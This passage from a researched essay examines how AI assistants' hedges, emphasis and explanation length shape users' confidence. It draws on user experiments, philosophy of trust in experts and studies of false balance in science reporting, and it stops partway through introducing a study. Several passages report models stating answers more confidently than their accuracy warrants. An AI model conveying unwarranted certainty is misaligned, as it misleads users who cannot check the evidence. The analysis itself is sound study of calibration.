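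Given one right and one wrong answer, a group of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations would have been more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models' default wording left out much of the information in those probabilities that could have helped readers judge the answers.

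Another group read explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence in the answer rose at each step, for every model. The Bayes factor for each step was above 100, meaning that the results were over 100 times more likely if the wording had an effect than if it had none. Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, short ones had a median of 24 to 34, and some answers came with no explanation. People trusted answers with longer explanations more, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In a more recent experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations also raised people's confidence without making them more accurate than they were when they saw only the AI's prediction.

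An assistant can sound more certain without mentioning certainty. A reader's confidence will probably rise if the assistant deletes "might" from an answer or adds three sentences of background. A company that monitored only its assistant's hedges would miss the effect of the added background.

Steyvers and colleagues then checked what would happen if the tone matched the model's internal probability. They kept only the ratings in which it already did, such as those where a low-probability answer came with "I am not sure". In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, however. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

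People who can look things up may gain more from a hedge. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a September 2023 experiment in which 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two groups, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

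| Condition | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers with no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced users' agreement with the system and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. First-person hedges also made users less willing to use the system in future, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such hedges even where they help users.

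Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group gives a different picture of the two kinds of hedge. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group (79.5% to 73.4%). The table is therefore not evidence that readers ignore an impersonal "it's unclear". They may discount the particular answer that contains it, whereas "I'm not sure" may affect their view of the whole system.

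The gain in accuracy depended on how often the AI was wrong. When it was right, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. When it was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. If these effects stayed the same for a better AI, hedges placed at random would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time (3.0 × 0.74 ≈ 8.4 × 0.26). For impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives about 57%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, and people would probably react differently to a more reliable system. But current assistants answer most ordinary factual questions correctly, so they would produce the benefit that Kim and colleagues found only if they hedged mainly where they were likely to be wrong.

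The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, both in that language and in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. When the opening stressed certainty, they relied on the reply 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

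Japanese speakers hedge more routinely than English speakers, and the models that Rathi and colleagues tested also hedged more in Japanese. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's confidence expressions were weak ones such as "I think", while in English 96% were moderate or strong. The study's bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, which cancelled the protection that the extra hedging might have given Japanese users against overconfident answers. A company that set one rate of hedging for all languages would therefore convey different amounts of doubt in each.

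Rathi and colleagues also report that people relied on plain replies even more than on emphatic ones. In Wu's experiment, too, plain answers moved people most and hedged answers least. Steyvers and colleagues found that "I am sure" raised confidence, but this does not conflict with the other two results because they compared it with "I am somewhat sure" and had no plain version in the same experiment.

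### How sure users become of themselves

An AI's confidence can also affect how sure people are of judgments they make without the AI. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 Americans to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age, occupation and years of education. Each participant made 120 predictions in three stages of 40 and rated their confidence in each prediction from 51% to 100%.

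In the first stage, participants worked alone. In the second, they worked with an AI that was right 80% of the time and stated 80.4% confidence on average, so it was almost perfectly calibrated. In each case, participants gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's, so it could influence their confidence only through earlier cases. In the third stage, they worked alone again. Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, and the other half received no feedback until the end.

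Li and colleagues measured the absolute difference between each person's average confidence and the AI's. This difference shrank by 0.42 standard deviations in the second stage. In the third stage, when the AI was no longer present, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Researchers call this convergence *confidence alignment*, and earlier studies had observed it between people who work together.

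Feedback weakened the effect. Without it, the distance shrank by 0.53 standard deviations while the AI was present and remained 0.41 smaller afterwards. With feedback, it shrank by 0.32 and was only 0.18 smaller afterwards, which was not a statistically significant difference from the start. People who could see their own mistakes had a better basis for their confidence than the AI's confidence. Contested questions seldom provide such feedback. People who form a view on the minimum wage, for example, don't immediately learn whether it is correct, so the condition without feedback is closer to their situation.

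The effect did not detectably differ whether the AI advised participants, worked with them as an equal partner or made the decisions while they only watched, so seeing the AI's confidence was apparently enough to produce it.

Participants' accuracy without the AI averaged 64% and did not change significantly between stages. An AI's 80% confidence is a reason to trust its prediction, but it doesn't measure how well the user predicts incomes. Whether aligning with the AI's confidence improved someone's calibration therefore depended on how confident they already were. The examples below are invented and assume a person who is right 64% of the time. The participant counts are from the second stage of Li and colleagues' study.

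| Participant's confidence | Number of participants | Example of a move towards the AI | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high, but below the AI's | 201 | 72% to 76% | Grows from 8 points to 12 |
| Too high, and above the AI's | 25 | 90% to 86% | Shrinks from 26 points to 22 |
| Too low, and below the AI's | 44 | 58% to 62% | Shrinks from 6 points to 2 |

Most participants were in the first group, for whom alignment made calibration worse. The third group's calibration improved only if their confidence didn't rise too far. Someone whose confidence went from 58% to 75% would end up further from their true accuracy than they began. So an honest, well-calibrated AI can make its users overconfident if it is better at the task than they are. Self-confidence also became a weaker indicator of accuracy. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident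 (a correlation of 0.17), but in the later stages this correlation almost disappeared (0.06 and 0.03).

The experiment leaves the size of the effect uncertain because every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence, and no comparison group worked through the stages without seeing it. Nearly everyone began less sure than the AI, so if people grow more confident with practice, that would also have moved them closer to 80%. Li and colleagues reply that some people who began surer than the AI became less sure, but people who score unusually high on one measurement tend to score lower on the next anyway. A stronger test would randomly assign people to equally accurate AIs that state 60%, 75% or 90% confidence.

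Newer experiments found effects in the same direction. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing people a single uncertainty figure for a language model's whole answer lowered their confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 4.09 out of 5, while marking the uncertainty of individual words had no significant effect. People in both experiments could draw on the AI's advice, so part of the change was reasonable. Neither experiment repeated the final stage of Li's study, and the evidence that people's confidence stays aligned with the AI's after the AI is gone still comes mainly from that study.

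### When hedges repel and emphasis fails

In Wu's experiment, people moved away from the AI's side after 22.7% of hedged answers and 17.6% of plain ones. Some of this movement came from participants misreading which side the AI was on. They did so in about 10% of cases, and then moved away from its actual side 75% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. But they misread plain, hedged and emphatic answers about equally often, so misreading cannot explain why people moved away more often after hedged answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that expressions of doubt reduced trust in the AI.

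There is another possible explanation, which would also connect these results with Li's. Perhaps an answer draws a person towards a particular level of confidence, and does not simply push them in one direction. If a user thinks a claim b% likely and the answer conveys a confidence of c%, the user may go some fraction w of the way:

belief after = b + w(c − b)

Suppose w is 0.4, and that a hedged answer in favour of a claim conveys 70% confidence and a plain one 90%. A user who starts at 40% confidence in the claim rises to 52% after the hedged answer and to 60% after the plain one. A user who starts at 85% rises to 87% after the plain answer but falls to 79% after the hedged one. This second user agrees with the AI throughout and has sensibly taken the hedging into account, but by Wu's measure would have moved away from the AI's side.

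In this model, the same hedge makes an answer less persuasive to people who disagree or are undecided and reduces the confidence of people who already firmly agree. If the model is right, a needless hedge on a question that experts regard as settled, such as whether vaccines cause autism, would persuade fewer doubters and leave some well-informed people less sure. Nobody has tested the model directly, and one of Wu's results is evidence against it being the whole explanation. Under the model, people who move away from the AI after hedged answers should mostly be those who started out firm, but across all tones, people who moved away tended to have started out slightly less sure.

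The model also suggests why emphasis adds so little. If a plain statement already conveys 90% confidence, adding "undoubtedly" can raise c by only a few points, but it may lower w if it makes the user suspicious. With c at 99% and w at 0.3, the user who starts at 40% would reach about 58%, slightly less than after the plain answer.

People are most likely to distrust a confident answer when accepting it means doing something they are reluctant to do. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents, along with the verdict of a supposed AI lie detector. The more confident the verdict, the more people departed from it, especially when the verdict was that the writer had lied. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people's overconfidence in their ability to spot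 lies, and also point to the social consequences of accusing someone. Part of the result may be arithmetic, because a judgment near the middle of the scale is further from an extreme verdict than from a moderate one. People followed the AI more closely the more accurate it appeared to be, so they were not rejecting its advice in general.

Hedges affect how people judge an AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), adding hedges to an AI partner's messages cut its apparent confidence from about 87 to 35 on a 100-point scale, even when the message was right and the hedge was misplaced. Misplaced hedges also made right answers seem less likely to be correct. People accepted fewer of the hedged messages too, but these drops were not statistically significant, so the effect on how confident the AI seemed was clearer than the effect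 on people's behaviour.

The results are therefore fairly consistent. Hedged answers influenced people less than plain ones in every experiment that compared them, but they usually still had some influence. Hedged answers seem most likely to reduce belief in a claim among people who already accept it. Emphatic answers generally influence people more than hedged ones, but not clearly more than plain ones, and they can fail when people have already committed to a view or dislike what the answer implies.

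### From paid experiments to ordinary conversations

All these experiments took place in short sessions with paid volunteers. Wu's lasted about half an hour, and 85% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree. They did not choose the questions and could not ask the AI anything or consult other sources. Seeing their earlier rating on the slider may have led some of them to change it because they thought the task called for a change. Wu and colleagues also excluded 10 people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. The AI was always right on those claims, so this rule would tend to remove people who had resisted its answers, but 10 people were too few to change the averages much.

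Users appear to react less visibly to hedges in real conversations than in the laboratory. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to an assistant, mostly ChatGPT. They sorted the replies into those that accepted the answer, those that asked for evidence or confirmation, and those that disputed it. After adjusting for the topic, the model and the length of the answer, they found that answers with hedging language had a 10% higher ratio of requests for evidence to acceptances and a 4% higher ratio of disputes to acceptances.

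By comparison, Kim's participants said they had searched the internet for 34% of the answers with first-person hedges and 23% of the other answers in the same group. The two results are compatible, because a chat doesn't record whether the user also opened a search engine. The word patterns that Biswas and Lin used to find hedges may also have matched many that readers barely notice. And because their study is observational, assistants may have hedged most on the kinds of question that users would have doubted anyway. Still, the study suggests that few users ask an assistant why it hedged.

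The experiments also tested few deeply held beliefs. Geography, medical trivia and strangers' incomes matter little to most participants, and Wu and colleagues chose opinions that people could reasonably agree or disagree with. They found that firmer beliefs shift less, which suggests that effects would be smaller on questions tied to religion or political party. Similarly, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that the odds of a person adopting a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% with each additional point of initial confidence.

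Learning how confident other people are can change some moral judgments, though. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge disputes from another Reddit forum, about matters such as money, family and work. Some participants then learned how confident other people on each side had been, but saw no arguments and weren't told how many people took each side. These participants changed sides or became less confident in 10.6% of their judgments, compared with 5.3% in a control group. Among judgments that had room to become more confident, 25.6% did so, compared with 8.6% in the control group. The study tested the effect of other people's confidence, not an AI's, and its everyday disputes are very different from a dispute about abortion.

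Researchers know little about how long such changes last. Wu and colleagues measured belief immediately after each answer, and all stages of Li's experiment took place in one session. Wu and colleagues cite work by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But that chatbot gave each person tailored counterarguments, and people may remember a good argument much longer than whether an answer began with "I'm not sure".

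## Why users seldom correct for an assistant's habits

Users can correct for an assistant's habits only if they know whether it sounds too sure or too unsure about the subject, and by roughly how much. On contested questions, they seldom have a way to find out. People who know that a friend exaggerates learn to discount what the friend says. If users could adjust for an assistant's confidence in the same way, its habits would have little effect on their beliefs.

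### Believing an expert without the expert's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig lists things he believed without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose that an expert, A, has evidence for a claim and a layperson, B, does not. B can have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, for example because B knows that A has studied the question for years. But B's reasons are about A, and they add nothing to the case for the claim itself.

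B may be unable to do the research, judge its quality or even understand it. Hardwig thinks that B should still defer to A, because someone who refused to rely on experts would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. B can ask other experts about A, but then B depends on them too. *Epistemic dependence*, in this sense, means believing something on the word of a source whose reasons one cannot check.

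Users who depend on an assistant for conclusions also depend on it for how confident to be in them. Someone who cannot evaluate studies of the minimum wage cannot tell how strongly the studies support a conclusion, so they have to trust the assistant's "probably" as well as the conclusion itself. They lack the knowledge they would need to correct the assistant's confidence directly.

Hardwig argues that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. An assistant adds a link to the chain, and the user often cannot see where the chain ends. An assistant's sentence about teenagers and social media may come from a large study, a press release or an error by the model, and it may be worded just as plainly in each case.

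Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an expert. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI as a source of testimony, points out that philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which current systems probably lack. But Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, argue that a system can be a justified source if it reliably tracks the truth, whether or not it understands anything.

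This dispute makes little practical difference to users, who need evidence that an assistant is reliable on the subject whether they regard it as an instrument, like a thermometer, or as an expert. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that some AI systems are authorities in their domains, but warns that they lack signs such as hesitation and self-doubt, which help people notice when a human expert is beyond their competence. AI assistants do sometimes hedge, but their hedges are an unreliable sign of error.

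### Five tests of a source

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues against Hardwig that trust in experts need not be blind. He describes five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, interests and biases, and track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that these tests rarely settle a lasting dispute, because applying them well takes expertise. He thinks people mostly use them to extend trust from sources they already accept to new ones.

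When two experts argue, a novice can learn something without fully following them. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman cautions that quick and smooth replies are an unreliable sign of expertise, since skilled debaters can produce them without being right. AI assistants reply quickly and smoothly on almost every subject, and will often argue either side on request. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people trust answers more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

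Users can still check the parts of an argument that need no expertise, such as whether a cited study exists and supports the claim. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) uses the term *epistemic access* for a user's practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an answer. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to show how they weighed conflicting evidence and to state what would make their conclusions fail. They add that the reasoning current models write out may be a plausible explanation of an answer reached another way. The argument may still be good, but the user then has to judge it on its merits, and novices depend on experts because they find that difficult.

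Agreement among sources is stronger evidence, provided that the sources are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let X mean that one source affirms a claim and Y that a second source does. The odds that the claim is true, after hearing both, are:

odds after = odds before × [P(X | true) / P(X | false)] × [P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false)]

The last ratio measures how much evidence the second source adds. If that source is just as likely to repeat the first source's claim when the claim is false as when it is true, the ratio is 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru with devoted followers, whose agreement gives no further reason to believe what the guru said.

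A second AI assistant's agreement is weaker evidence when the two assistants tend to make the same errors. As an invented example, suppose that each assistant affirms 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and that the user starts at even odds. One assistant's "yes" raises the probability that a claim is true to 75%. If the assistants' errors were independent, a second "yes" would raise it to 90%. But if the second assistant affirms 80% of the false claims that the first affirms, and 95% of the true ones, its "yes" raises the probability only to 78%. Nobody knows how many errors leading assistants share on contested questions, but if they share a substantial number, a user who assumes independence will become too confident.

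Disagreement between assistants is more useful, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong or that the question is open. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) describes Tsukada's method of putting the same query to several models separately and classifying the discrepancies. The method suits a researcher with time and some knowledge of the field better than someone with a passing question about the minimum wage.

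Credentials work for people because established experts have examined the holder. An assistant's nearest equivalent is a benchmark score, but Marchal and colleagues note that most tests of factual accuracy are narrow sets of questions with fixed answers. A high score is a good reason to trust the assistant on similar questions. *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, a thesis, likewise concludes that a language model is a credible expert only in limited circumstances. One of Lange's rules is not to defer to a system on questions outside the domain in which someone has validated it. By that rule, users should not simply defer to an assistant on whether social media makes teenagers depressed, because nobody can yet score its answers. Few users know where an assistant's validated domain ends, though, and the assistant's tone may not change when a conversation moves outside it.

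AI assistants seem to have fewer conflicts of interest than many human experts. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, argues that language models have no careers or industry ties to protect, although their training still gives them biases and implicit values.

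The company behind the assistant does have an interest in people liking the answers and coming back, even if it has no stake in the minimum wage debate. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges made people less willing to use a system again, so the test of interests gives users some reason to suspect under-hedging. But they can't use the test to work out which answers to discount, or by how much. It also doesn't help them choose a second assistant, because rival companies want people to come back too. Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field especially hard for a novice to detect.

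Track record may be the best of the five tests. Ordinary people cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. If a source keeps making claims that later prove correct, a novice can conclude that it has expertise without acquiring any. This works well for AI assistants on practical matters, where users can see whether the code runs or the tap stops dripping.

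Contested questions are rarely settled clearly enough for users to check predictions against the outcome. Levy gives the example of the 2008 recession. Researchers have linked it to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, but other research finds that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. If experts still disagree about past deaths, a layperson can't use the record to judge anyone's predictions. Users may instead trust an assistant on contested questions because it has been reliable on code and recipes. That is reasonable up to a point, but the assistant's calibration may differ between subjects, and the company may have replaced the model since the user formed an opinion of it.

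### Learning a system's habits from feedback

Users can learn to read a system's tone if they quickly find out whether its answers were right. The main evidence is *Relying on the Unreliable*, an early study by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024). In 2023, they put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all now obsolete, using 49 different wordings of the instructions. Under the basic instructions, only 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt. When the instructions asked for the model's confidence or reasoning, 20% of answers stressed certainty and 14% hedged. The emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, so the wording gave some indication of accuracy but was far too confident.

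The researchers then used some of the models' phrases in a game. Participants in the United States saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries and replies from an AI called Marvin, and chose whether to rely on each reply or look up the answer later. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening words of 106 replies. They relied on nearly 90% of both the emphatic openings and the plain ones, such as "The answer is", but on about 10% of the hedged ones. Participants apparently treated the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, although the models nearly always left hedges out.

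Three more groups of 25 people played 50 rounds each, saw Marvin's full answer and learned after every round whether they had chosen well. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up.

For one group, Marvin stressed that it was certain whenever it was right and hedged whenever it was wrong. These participants started well and were almost perfect after about 20 rounds, when they relied on 99% of emphatic answers and about 1% of hedged ones. Over the whole game, 97% of their choices were correct.

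For another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers emphatically in the first 20 rounds and was calibrated for the remaining 30. These participants chose correctly 76% of the time in the early rounds and 86% in the later ones, so they had not fully recovered by the end. For the last group, Marvin hedged on five right answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants did worse at first (66%), but reached 98% once Marvin was calibrated.

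Zhou and colleagues conclude that people can unlearn the effects of an underconfident system but struggle to do so with an overconfident one. In the early rounds, though, people using the overconfident system could hardly have done better. About two-thirds of Marvin's emphatic answers were still right, so the best strategy available was to rely on all of them. Someone who always followed Marvin's tone would have chosen correctly in 15 of the first 20 rounds, or 75%, almost the same as the participants' rate.

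The lasting damage seems to have been mainly that participants became suspicious of Marvin's answers. In the overconfident group, participants relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% in the comparison group, even though every hedged answer they saw was wrong. If that 9% also holds for the last 30 rounds, about two-thirds of their mistakes in those rounds came from refusing emphatic answers that were right. They had no way of knowing that Marvin had improved. Thirty rounds is also a short time to regain trust, and the groups were small. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some slow learners, so the study probably overstates how easily people learn.

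Marvin's habits were also much simpler than a real assistant's. In the calibrated game, tone was a perfect guide to accuracy, so users could learn the pattern in a few rounds. If a real assistant's plain statements convey 90% confidence but are right 80% of the time, a user would have to learn the outcome of about 85 such answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a standard statistical test. Few people keep that sort of record, even for questions with clear answers. For questions about the minimum wage, even the first result may take decades. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues were less swayed by an AI's confidence when they learned immediately whether their own predictions were right.

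People's preferences don't reliably correct an assistant's habits either. Reward models tend to penalise hedges, and Zhou and colleagues found the same bias in the human comparisons used to train one of them. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. The raters' bias was slight, but it applied to hedges in general, including warranted ones.

### Checking, distrust and discounting

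Users can also compare an assistant's answer with other sources, without settling the question themselves. Goldman distinguishes the main questions in a field from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what researchers make of it. A user who finds a good review of the research may still not know whether social media makes teenagers depressed, but will learn that the studies conflict and that a flat "yes" was too confident. Similarly, a user can learn from a major scientific body's statement on vaccines that an assistant's hedging was needless.

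This defence works only if people check answers, and they seem to check a minority of them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one group searched the internet for under a quarter of the unhedged answers, although half of the AI's answers were wrong. More recent evidence on everyday use is indirect, since the chat logs that Biswas and Lin analysed in 2026 do not record searches made elsewhere. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, a third of chatbot news users had asked a chatbot to judge a news source, so they were relying on it to assess the sources they might otherwise have used to check it.

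Checking an assistant's answer against another source may also be less independent than it looks, because AI may have written that source too. Google puts AI summaries above many of its search results, and Marchal and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that AI had written all or part of about 9% of newly published American news articles. Most articles would still offer a separate view, and a reader who goes to a named expert or an original study avoids the problem.

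Distrust of AI is another defence. Wu and colleagues' participants resisted the AI more on opinions than on factual claims, and Loconte and colleagues' participants resisted an AI's confident accusations of lying. But general distrust is different from correcting for a habit. In the simple model from earlier, a user moves some fraction w of the way from their own estimate to the confidence the answer conveys. Distrust reduces w, whereas a user who knows the assistant's habit adjusts the conveyed confidence.

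The invented figures below are for a user who first thinks a claim is 40% likely. The fraction w is 0.4, or 0.2 if the user distrusts AI.

| Assistant's habit | Takes the wording at face value | Knows the habit and adjusts | Distrusts AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too sure: conveys 90% when the evidence warrants 70% | 60% | 52% | 50% |
| Too unsure: conveys 70% when the evidence warrants 95% | 52% | 62% | 46% |

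Distrusting an overconfident assistant happens to work about as well as knowing that it is overconfident, but distrust makes the error worse when the assistant is too unsure. A person who distrusts AI on every political subject would therefore be partly protected from overconfident claims about the minimum wage, but would also learn less from a correct answer about climate change, particularly if that answer was needlessly hedged.

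Users may learn to ignore disclaimers that appear everywhere, as Rathi and colleagues' bilingual participants seemed partly to do in Japanese. In Zhou's study, the group that saw an underconfident Marvin also recovered quickly from its needless hedges. If people discount routine hedges, over-hedging will do less harm than its frequency suggests. But an assistant that hedges on almost everything then has no easy way to signal real doubt, because readers will ignore a warranted "I'm not sure" along with the rest.

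In everyday use, people may also notice over-hedging more easily than under-hedging. Hedges prompt some users to look up the answer, as they did in Kim's experiment, and those users may find that the assistant was right. Unhedged statements give users less reason to check, so they will discover fewer of the errors in them.

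## What a hedge tells the public about expert opinion

A hedge can also change what people think experts believe. Suppose an assistant answers a question about climate change by saying, "Some scientists think that human activity is warming the planet." The sentence is true, but a reader could reasonably conclude that many other scientists disagree. Most people cannot evaluate climate research, so they depend on what they think experts believe. An answer that makes experts seem divided gives these readers a reason to hold their own view less firmly.

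Other hedges are more ambiguous. "It's unclear" might mean that the assistant lacks information, that the studies are imprecise or that researchers disagree. Only the last is about expert opinion, but if the public already argues about a subject, readers may well assume that experts do too. Researchers have tested such inferences mainly with news stories and scientists' statements, and some of the results may not apply to AI assistants.

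### Choosing which doubt to mention

Communication researchers call this kind of influence *framing*, and it can mislead people without saying anything false. The political scientist Robert Entman defined framing in 1993 as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it (quoted in Gustafson and Rice, 2020, *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*).

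Gustafson and Rice argue that mentioning uncertainty is a form of framing, and they distinguish four kinds of uncertainty. The example sentences below are invented, and the last column gives the review's findings.

| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Effect on belief and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient (a known gap in knowledge) | "Few studies have followed teenagers for more than a year." | Mixed |
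| Technical (a range or probability) | "Heavy use raises the risk by 2% to 12%." | Positive or none |
| Consensus (disagreement among experts or studies) | "Researchers disagree about whether social media causes depression." | Negative or none |
| Scientific (any finding may change) | "Future research could overturn this conclusion." | Mixed, from very few studies |

All four sentences could be true at once, but a short answer has room for only one or two. An assistant that gave the range and one that mentioned the disagreement would both be accurate, but their users would form different impressions of the field. If training makes "researchers disagree" an assistant's standard way to express doubt, it will give users the impression that experts are divided on many subjects, including some where the uncertainty comes from a lack of data.

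The review covers 48 publications, with 68 experiments and 38,947 participants. Gustafson and Rice count an effect as negative if people believed the message less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice. Seventeen publications found negative effects of consensus uncertainty. According to the review, no publication found a positive effect of consensus uncertainty or a negative effect of technical uncertainty, but its table of results contains an exception to each claim. In a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields, reported disagreement improved readers' opinion of the state of scientific knowledge. In a 1995 study of chemical hazards, giving a range raised trust in the source but made it seem less expert.

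Some of the negative effects are also less striking than they sound. In several of the 17 publications, the main effect was that readers thought scientists were less certain, which is close to what the message had told them. If experts really do disagree, as they do on the minimum wage, a reader who becomes less confident has learned something true, but reports of disagreement do harm when they exaggerate how divided the experts are.

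Counting significant results also reveals little about how large the effects are. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* and found small effects. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while consensus uncertainty had an effect of −0.12. They group technical uncertainty with consensus uncertainty rather than with admitted gaps in knowledge, so we can be less sure than the earlier review suggests that ranges do no harm.

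*The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) provides the most direct comparison. The experiment, with 2,247 Americans, tested all four kinds of uncertainty on climate change, the labelling of genetically modified food and the hazards of machinery. Only consensus uncertainty, meaning disagreement among experts, had significant negative effects, and only for climate change. That is also the most politically divisive of the three topics, so reports of disagreement may matter most where the public is already divided.

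### False balance and manufactured doubt

Concern about false balance began with newspapers. American reporters traditionally gave roughly equal attention to the legitimate spokespeople on each side of a dispute, partly because they seldom had the time or expertise to check who was right. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how this norm affected coverage of global warming in four leading newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The study sampled about every sixth of the 3,543 news stories on the subject from 1988 to 2002. Of the 636 stories sampled, 340 dealt with whether human activity contributed to the warming.

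| How the story treated the human contribution | Share of the 340 stories |
|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 52.65% |
| Gave both sides but emphasised the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Emphasised doubts about the human contribution | 6.18% |
| Presented only the human contribution | 5.88% |

Boykoff and Boykoff compared this coverage with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In every year from 1990 onwards, the share of balanced stories was significantly higher than the science justified.

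The study measured what newspapers printed, not what readers believed. A critic on the blog Inkstain raised this problem in *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), pointing out that surveys had repeatedly shown Americans accepting that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a later post on the same blog, complained that the study mixed up scientific questions with questions about what governments should do. The complaint about policy does not affect the table, which covers only the science, and the critic agreed that the study had found a real problem in coverage of the science. The objection about readers' beliefs is more serious, because it suggests that years of balanced coverage did not stop most people from accepting the scientific view. But a survey that records only which side people take would not detect a loss of confidence among those who accept the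 claim.

The norm of balance also helped people who wanted the science to look less settled than it was. *Manufactured doubt* means deliberately making experts appear to disagree, and Gustafson and Rice give tobacco and climate science as the standard examples. Such a campaign can succeed without persuading anyone that the experts are wrong, because it only has to supply a spokesperson whom reporters can quote as the other side. Policymakers can then cite this doubt to justify delay. In December 2002, according to Boykoff and Boykoff, officials in George W. Bush's administration cited "numerous uncertainties" about global warming when they called for a decade of research before any compulsory measures.

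AI assistants learn from text, and *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that their answers probably reflect mainstream science most of the time because mainstream views dominate online text on technical subjects. A handful of dissenters should therefore have less influence over an assistant than over a reporter who gives each side equal space. This protection is probably weaker for subjects such as vaccine safety, on which dissenters have written a great deal.

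### Whether a count of experts corrects the impression

One obvious remedy is to say how many experts are on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this is enough. He showed each of 393 people one of four statements, using real answers from a panel of economists at leading American universities.

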